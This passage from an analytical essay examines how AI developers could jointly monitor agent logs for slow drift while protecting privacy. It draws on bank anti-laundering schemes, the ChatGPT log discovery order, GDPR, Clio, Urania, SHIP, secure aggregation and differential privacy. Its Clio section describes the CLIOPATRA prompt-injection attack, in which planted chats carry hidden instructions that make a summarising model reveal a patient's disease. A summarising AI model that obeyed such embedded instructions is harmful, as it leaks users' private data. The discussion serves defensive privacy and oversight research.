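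In the meantime, TMNL monitored only payments by businesses. According to BIS, the banks sent it the time, value and destination of each payment, but replaced names and account numbers with codes that only a bank's own key could reverse. TMNL could therefore see that money from one coded company had been split up and recombined at another, and leave the banks to identify the companies.

It is hard to tell how well this worked. *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands*, by TMNL's chief executive, Siegers, presents the pool as a success and says it looked for patterns no single bank could see. That is an insider's judgement, and there seems to be no public comparison, of the kind Aurora made, between what the pool found and what the banks would have found alone.

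The government's bill would have gone much further than TMNL's existing work by letting banks pool the transactions of all their clients, except private individuals' payments under €100. The Dutch privacy regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warned that this could lead to "unprecedented mass surveillance by banks". It objected to the scale of the scheme, in which algorithms would search one central database of every account holder's payments. Security Management's *Conceptwetsvoorstel aanpak witwassen komt neer op bancair sleepnet* reports that the regulator considered this in essence a banking dragnet. The Council of State, which advises on Dutch bills, also called the measure massive and unprecedented.

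The government revised the bill, but in January 2023 the regulator told parliament that its main objections still stood. Ministers understood the regulator to think that the plan could not be made lawful, and asked it to explain. It did so in *Nadere toelichting standpunten wetsvoorstel plan van aanpak witwassen* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2023).

Privacy-Web's *AP waarschuwt voor bancair sleepnet* quotes the chairman of the banks' association, who replied that joint monitoring was "the only way to discover such transaction patterns and criminal networks". Nobody at the four banks in the example could have named a suspect in advance, so a search limited to suspects would have missed the trail. But a search that includes everyone examines the payments of a great many people who have done nothing wrong. Another article, Privacy-Web's *Dit betekent nieuwe Europese wet voor vooruitstrevende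 witwasaanpak Nederlandse banken*, objects that banks that pool transactions go looking for crime, which is arguably the government's job, instead of acting as gatekeepers who report what they notice.

European law settled the rules for joint transaction monitoring before the Dutch parliament did. A government comparison, *Verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke transactiemonitoring*, shows that the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation is broader than the Dutch bill in that it lets all the kinds of business that must watch for laundering work together, in any sector and anywhere in the EU. It is narrower in that they may share transaction data only about clients who are associated with a higher risk or about whom they need more information, whereas the bill covered nearly everyone.

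By February 2024 the press was reporting that TMNL could not continue in its existing form (Mondaq, *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire*). That July the banks decided to wind it down because its model was incompatible with the regulation (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*). The regulation will apply from July 2027.

Coding the names did not save TMNL, because the regulation limits whose transactions banks may share, even when the names are coded. Stronger encryption might not have helped either. BIS warns that encrypted records may still count as personal data if someone holds a key to restore the names. Developers planning to pool agents' logs would therefore need to ask a privacy regulator about the pool's purpose and scope before choosing the technology.

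The consultancy Projective Group is more hopeful about the new rules, which it expects to leave more room for collaboration through "partnerships for information sharing" (*EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert*, 2025). The Dutch privacy regulator accepts wider sharing only if the measures are demonstrably effective and protect privacy well enough, according to Security Management's *AP kritisch op uitvoering nieuwe anti-witwaswet*. It is reasonable to require proof of effectiveness, but that proof is hard to provide in advance because the best evidence would come from running the pool. One way to get it would be a trial with a fixed end date and a published comparison between the pool's results and those the banks get on their own.

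### Singapore's sharing on suspicion

Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, launched a platform called COSMIC with six large banks in April 2024. A bank may share a customer's details on the platform only when the customer shows enough warning signs. The first phase covers the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons proliferation.

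A bank can use COSMIC to ask another bank about a customer, send another bank information unprompted, or put a customer on a shared watchlist. The more serious steps require stronger signs of wrongdoing. Parliament changed the law in 2023 to permit this sharing, so COSMIC started with the legal basis that TMNL was still waiting for.

In the four-bank example, the banks would share nothing through COSMIC until someone became suspicious. If Bank D noticed that the consultancy had no staff and no website, it might have grounds to ask Banks B and C about the two payments, and their answers could lead to Bank A. If nobody at Bank D noticed, each bank's records would stay at that bank.

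This protects ordinary customers much better than TMNL's model, but the harm from mistakes falls more heavily on people whom a bank wrongly suspects. BIS notes that banks sometimes drop customers because checking them costs more than they bring in, and a warning from another bank could encourage that. Singapore's rules require each bank to make its own assessment before it ends a relationship. Developers that shared suspicions about a rival's agents would need a similar rule, or marketplaces might shut those agents out before anyone found the cause of the problem.

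### Which kind of sharing slow drift requires

TMNL's continuous pooling could find patterns nobody had suspected, but it also meant monitoring many innocent businesses. COSMIC shares information about far fewer customers, but someone has to suspect a customer first. The EU's regulation moves European banks towards COSMIC's model.

Detecting slow drift requires some form of continuous data collection, because there may be no suspect to investigate. In both the worked example and the German petrol market, the change was visible only across many routine records, and no single deal or price would have given anyone grounds to examine them.

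But detecting drift doesn't require a pool as detailed as TMNL's. Money laundering investigators need records of particular accounts because they have to follow the money from one bank to the next. Drift appears as a rising failure rate across a whole group, so a common body needs only monthly totals for each pair of developers to detect it. The objection that pooling is a dragnet is much weaker against such totals, provided that no group is so small that its total describes one customer.

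Sharing on suspicion then becomes useful as a second step. A rise in the failure rate for A's and B's agents can be the warning sign that allows the two companies to exchange particular conversations. They would have to stop deleting the relevant logs as soon as they saw the rise, and with a monthly count, the logs of even some recent conversations might already be gone.

Totals would still miss any change that nobody had thought to count, such as the agents' shorthand. Developers could therefore also keep a small random sample of conversations for several years, so that investigators could later use it to answer new questions. The privacy objection would apply to this sample too, but the sample would affect far fewer people than a complete pool.

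## Counting patterns across companies' AI logs without sharing the logs

Monthly totals would reveal far less than pooled records like the Dutch banks', but someone has to compute them from logs full of private material. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. The log of the hardware purchase contains the buyer's spending limit. Users supplied this information to get a task done, and few expected rival companies or an oversight body to study it. The privacy objection to pooling AI logs is therefore that it exposes people's data and also uses it for a purpose they never agreed to.

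### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

A copyright case has already tested part of this objection. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for training its models on their work without permission, and they wanted to see what ChatGPT tells its users. Jones Walker's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked for 120 million conversations and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search that sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang instead ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026.

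OpenAI (2025) had objected that more than 99.99 per cent of the conversations were, as the plaintiffs conceded, unrelated to their claims. That left fewer than 2,000 related conversations. Wang found the rest relevant too, because they could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the original articles. Someone looking for drift would similarly need ordinary conversations as a baseline.

Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but found that the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and the court's confidentiality order protected those interests well enough. He also noted that users had "voluntarily submitted" their conversations to OpenAI. That is true, but they did so to get answers, so it doesn't address the complaint about purpose. The ruling also doesn't permit developers to pool logs on their own initiative.

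Removing identifying details was difficult. Ten days after Stein's decision, Wang called OpenAI's redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them and remove less text, according to *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026). Anyone pooling redacted conversations would face the same choice between text that reveals too much and text that is of little use.

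The case also shows that a court can order a company to hand over stored conversations for a purpose that neither the company nor its users chose. A common body that held only totals would have much less to hand over.

Users may object even when the outsiders work for the developer. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users proposed a class action alleging that "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

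### What European privacy law requires

Two rules in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) address these concerns. Under purpose limitation, a company that collects personal data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. Data minimisation allows the company to use only the data it needs. The GDPR treats statistical work as compatible with the original purpose if the company applies suitable safeguards, so a monthly failure count is much more likely to meet both rules than a shared store of transcripts.

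The GDPR applies to producing an anonymous total from logs that contain personal data, even though it does not apply to anonymous data itself. Each developer would therefore need a legal basis for the counting.

Whether a total is anonymous depends partly on who receives it, because the same data can be identifiable to one recipient and anonymous to another. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the board of European privacy regulators, starts from whether the data relate to an identifiable person. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the draft's three criteria are that nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to other data about that person or infer something specific about them. The board took comments on the draft until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy (2026).

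These rules protect people but don't cover trade secrets. Even if a total is anonymous under the GDPR, a rival could still learn from it how many deals a developer's agents handle.

### Summarising logs inside each company

Before companies can add up their counts, each has to turn its conversations into something countable. Anthropic's Clio does this without staff reading the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe these steps:

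1. A language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. A program groups conversations with similar answers.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group.
4. The system discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes any group whose description still contains private information.

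In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio put 94 per cent into the right broad category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, developer A in the invented market could process its 640,000 monthly interactions for about $312, though agents' logs may be longer than chats, which would raise the cost.

Clio can also find patterns nobody was looking for. Anthropic used it to discover a network of automated accounts generating spam for search engines, although the coordination was not visible in individual conversations. A developer could look for a new shorthand among its own agents in the same way.

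In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research teams query the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. Each team received summaries of about 250,000 conversations but never saw the conversations. Anthropic found that a badly worded question could produce misleading categories, and that such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying text. If a question requires the model to find a problem in every conversation, the model will report one even when there is none. A pool that used the question "What went wrong in this negotiation?" would record failures in good deals unless "nothing" was a permitted answer.

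Clio's privacy protection depends on language models following instructions, so an attacker can try to defeat it by putting other instructions in chats. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested this attack in *CLIOPATRA*, using a local copy of Clio containing invented medical chats. Their attacker knows a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and writes chats that resemble the patient's but contain hidden instructions to reveal private details. The attacker submits one chat fewer than the minimum group size, so Clio keeps the group only if the patient's chat joins it. The description Clio publishes of the group may then name the patient's disease. The attack worked in up to 65 per cent of cases, and its confident answers were almost always right.

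Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for the reward, because outsiders don't know a study's questions or dates in advance and the planted chats would have to survive random sampling. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that privacy testers at Imperial College London spent two weeks on the pilot's results without identifying anyone. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in time to plant chats, and that the privacy test did not cover this. Kairouz works at Google and helped design a competing system, but the attack's success rate doesn't depend on his judgement, because a program checks each answer against the true disease.

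A monitor for drift would be easier to attack than Anthropic's pilot, because the same questions would have to be repeated every month. Anthropic says it would revisit its assumptions if it supported studies over time. Attackers would not need their own accounts with the developer, because messages from their agents would be recorded in the other agent's log and could contain hidden instructions for the summarising model.

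The competing system, Google's *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person's data. It adds random noise when it forms the groups, measures their sizes and counts their keywords. The model that writes the descriptions receives only keywords from a fixed list, so it cannot copy a patient's details out of a chat.

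This protection removes a lot of detail. With the weakest privacy setting, Urania covered 72 per cent of the topics that a version without privacy protection found. With the strongest, it covered 8 per cent, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. A language model judged Urania's summaries better 62 to 70 per cent of the time, but gave both systems' summaries less than 1.4 out of 5 on average. Google has since applied Urania to real conversations about generating images, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026).

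A newer Google system, SHIP, starts from the questions an analyst wants to answer. It turns each conversation into a row of categories, then publishes an artificial table with similar statistics. In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested the system on WildChat, a public collection of conversations. SHIP answered 53 to 63 per cent of factual questions correctly, compared with 6 to 7 per cent for Urania. The comparison favours SHIP, which is built for such questions, while Urania is built for open exploration. SHIP scored highest at its strictest privacy setting, which suggests that differences of a few points between settings are partly due to chance.

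SHIP does badly with long sequences. Its results made conversations that moved through several topics look shorter than they were. It might have the same difficulty with tasks that pass through four agents.

### Adding up counts without revealing them

Suppose companies A, B and C count 120, 45 and 35 failed deals in a month. Secure aggregation lets them compute the total from random pieces of each count, without revealing their own numbers.

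The companies agree to keep only the last three digits of any total, so 2,120 becomes 120. Each company splits its count into three shares. It picks two at random from 0 to 999, then chooses the third so that all three add up to its count. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other two companies.

| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Sum without thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
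| A's count | 412 | 873 | 835 | 120 |
| B's count | 290 | 604 | 151 | 45 |
| C's count | 777 | 318 | 940 | 35 |
| Sum without thousands | 479 | 795 | 926 | 200 |

Each company adds up the shares it holds and publishes only that sum. The three published sums, 479, 795 and 926, add up to 2,200, so the total is 200. B has seen one of A's shares, 873, but A could have sent that number whatever its count was.

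The calculation takes almost no computing power. The simple version fails if one company drops out before publishing its sum, though more complex versions can recover from this.

A more serious limit is that the total reveals information about the individual counts. B can subtract its own 45 failures from the total and learn that A and C had 155 between them. If B and C share their counts, they can work out A's exactly. The problem is worst for the failure rate for one pair of developers, which would be the most useful figure for detecting drift. Only A and B hold records of A–B deals, so each could subtract its own count from the total and learn the other's. Secure aggregation would hide their separate counts only from C and the public.

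### Adding noise to the total

Differential privacy protects the people behind a total by making it slightly wrong. Liu and colleagues use the standard definition:

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

Here M is the method that produces the published result, and D and D′ are two sets of records that differ only in one protected unit, such as a conversation or all of one user's records. E is any set of possible results. The smaller ε is, the less the published result can depend on that unit. δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails, and it is zero in the example below. At ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with a person's data as without it.

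A common way to meet this limit for a count is to add Laplace noise, a random number that is usually near zero. Its scale is k/ε, where k is the largest number of events one user can add to the count. If one user can add 20 failures, removing that user could change the total from 200 to 180, so the noise has to be large enough to make those totals hard to tell apart.

| Failures one user can add | Scale of the noise at ε = 1 | Standard deviation | Published total, 95% of the time |
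|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 197 to 203 |
| 20 | 20 | 28 | 140 to 260 |

The companies have to enforce the limit by ignoring each user's failures after the twentieth, which makes the total too low if some users have many more. They can't easily enforce it across companies. Someone with accounts at A, B and C could add 60 failures to the total, which would weaken that person's protection from ε = 1 to ε = 3. To prevent this, the companies would have to work out which users they share, which would create a new privacy problem.

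The strength of the privacy protection depends heavily on the unit it covers. Urania protects one conversation at a time, so someone with hundreds of conversations gets much less protection. Anyone pooling agents' logs would also have to decide whether to protect deployers, which may run thousands of deals.

If each company adds its own noise before splitting its count, none of them has to trust the others to add it. With a limit of 20 failures, this raises the noise's standard deviation from 28 to about 49. B could still learn about A's business by subtracting its own count from the total to get a rough estimate of A's, because the noise is only large enough to hide one user.

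Protection also weakens with every publication. If the companies publish 12 monthly totals at ε = 1 each, the limit for someone who appears in all of them is ε = 12. That limit guarantees almost no protection, because a result could be about 163,000 times as likely with that person's data as without it.

### Matching the two sides of a deal

The total of 200 may count some failures twice, because A and B can both report the same failed deal. Private set intersection lets two companies find the entries on both their lists, or just count them, without revealing the rest. A and B could also use it to count contradictions, such as deliveries that A's buyers recorded as late and B's sellers recorded as on time.

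One common method scrambles each deal's reference number twice, once with each company's secret key. In a toy version, the reference becomes the number 5, A's key is 3, B's key is 7, and both companies keep only the remainder after dividing by 23.

1. A raises 5 to the power of 3 and gets 10. B raises 5 to the power of 7 and gets 17.
2. They exchange these results.
3. A raises 17 to the power of 3, and B raises 10 to the power of 7. Both get 14.

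The result is the same in either order, so a deal on both lists produces a match. With numbers this small, A could quickly work out B's key, but real systems use numbers so large that this is impractical.

Scrambling without secret keys would be much weaker. A five-digit reference such as 90218 has only 100,000 possible values, so a company could scramble all of them and look up which one matches a scrambled reference.

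The method needs some computation for every entry, but an ordinary server could easily handle 200,000 A–B deals a month. It is harder to get both companies to record the same reference for each deal, because shared references usually don't exist yet outside a single marketplace. If the references are easy to guess, B could fill its list with invented ones to find out which deals A has on record. The agents could prevent this by creating a long random reference at the start of each deal. Matching can't help when the other agent is self-hosted and its owner submits no list.

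### Secure hardware and what it requires people to trust

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, which even the computer's owner cannot normally read. The chip also signs a statement identifying the program, so outsiders can check that the computer is running the one they approved.

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a system that combines this hardware with language models and differentially private totals. Outside verifiers can detect certain breaches of its privacy rules even if the company running it doesn't cooperate.

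A pool could use such hardware to examine both sides of a deal together. A and B would send their encrypted logs to the sealed area, where a model could detect that the two agents had interpreted the delivery date differently. Private set intersection could find such a deal only if both companies had already coded its outcome. Computing on encrypted data without such hardware is much slower and proved impractical in Project Aurora.

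But the companies would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, the people who checked the program and whoever controls updates. In 2018 researchers published Foreshadow, an attack that read protected data from the sealed areas of Intel chips and extracted keys that the chips used to prove what they were running. Intel released fixes, but fixes can't undo the exposure of logs that an attacker has already copied.

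The hardware also can't verify that the approved program makes good judgements. If a message in a log contains hidden instructions, the model in the sealed area may follow them, as it would anywhere else. Noise added to the published totals limits how much this could reveal about one person, but the count could still be wrong.

### A common shift and a rare pattern

Noisy totals can still reveal a slow change that affects many deals. A's and B's agents make 2.4 million deals with each other a year. If the failure rate rises from 1.0 per 1,000 deals in one year to 1.2 in the next, failures increase by 480, from 2,400 to 2,880. The table compares that increase with the random variation in the difference between the two years, including Laplace noise at ε = 1 for each year. In the worked example, the ratio had to be about 2.8 for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change.

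| Failures one contributor can add in a year | What the pool publishes | Standard deviation of the difference | Increase divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise added | Yearly totals | 73 | 6.6 |
| 1 | Yearly totals | 73 | 6.6 |
| 20 | Yearly totals | 83 | 5.8 |
| 20 | Monthly totals, which readers add up | 156 | 3.1 |
| 240 | Yearly totals | 485 | 1.0 |

Protecting ordinary users would therefore barely affect how well the pool can be used to detect this shift. Publishing monthly totals makes detection harder, because each total has its own noise, but the increase still shows. If the pool also has to hide a deployer that could account for 240 failures a year, the noise is about as large as the increase. For large deployers, a confidentiality agreement may work better than noise.

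A rare pattern is much harder to find. Suppose agents belonging to five users trade hardware in a circle, making 12 trades a month. If the noise has to hide up to 20 events per user, it is often larger than 12 and hides the pattern. If the pool protects only single trades, the 12 trades would stand out, but the five users would have little protection. No algorithm can fully avoid this, because a method that hides one user's contribution also hides most of what a very small group does.

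The companies might not even get a category for the pattern. SHIP publishes a category that it finds in the data only if its noisy count exceeds a threshold:

τ = 1 + σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 10 and δ is one in a million, the threshold is about 49 conversations. Clio's minimum group size has a similar effect to this threshold. SHIP also lets a model suggest categories from general knowledge, which helps with rare patterns that are already familiar but not with ones nobody has imagined.

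To find such a group, investigators would need identifiable records and a reason to look at them. Singapore's banks have both when they share information about a suspicious customer.

### False and selective counts

None of these techniques can show that a company told the truth. If A reports 12 failures instead of 120, the total falls from 200 to 92 and the calculation still works. Secure aggregation makes the lie harder to notice, because nobody sees A's figure. Secure hardware can prove that the right program ran, but not that A gave it all the logs.

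The companies can check one another where their records overlap. If company B records 100 failed deals with company A's agents and A reports almost none, an auditor has a reason to examine both sets of logs. The auditor has to act before the companies delete those logs. A company can also leave records out for legitimate reasons, such as a contract that bars it from storing a customer's conversations. It should then at least report how much of its traffic the count covers.

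Arguments over completeness can become bitter. In July 2026 the news organisations in the New York Times case asked the judge to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted conversation logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search for their content (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). These are a litigant's claims, which a judge can assess. Without a court overseeing it, a voluntary pool would need its own right to audit.

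Customers could also distort the count. A limit of 20 failures per account reduces each account's influence, but a person with many accounts could still have a large effect. Owners on Moltbook at one point had an average of 88 agents each. If each of an owner's 88 agents had a separate account and reported 20 false failures, that owner could add 1,760 to a true total of 200.

### Shared categories and identifiers

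Classification errors could distort the counts more than the privacy noise. Of 200,000 A–B deals in a month, about 200 fail. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good deals adds nearly 2,000 false failures. If real failures then rise by 20 per cent, the flagged total rises by only 40, or less than 2 per cent. An update that raised the classifier's error rate from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent would add about 200 false failures, five times the real increase.

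The companies could reduce this problem by counting events that need no interpretation, such as refunds and late deliveries. For everything else, they could run each new version of their classifiers on the same set of test deals and correct for any change. The test deals would have to resemble real ones. When Anthropic had its outside researchers try their questions on WildChat first, some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations.

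Counts for each pair of developers also require a counterparty label, and matching requires the deal reference. If the agents did not record these fields, no cryptographic method can supply them.

The published tools also mostly cover the wrong traffic for this purpose. Tamkin and colleagues and Anthropic's 2026 pilot both left out business customers and everyone using Claude through the API. The ChatGPT order excluded OpenAI's business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Many agents that buy, sell and negotiate for companies would run through those services, so developers would need their business customers' agreement to include that traffic.

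None of the systems described here combines logs from several developers. It is unclear whether any developers had privately tried a joint count by December 2026, but outside access to even one company's data was still new. Anthropic believed its pilot was the first in which outside researchers ran public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data.
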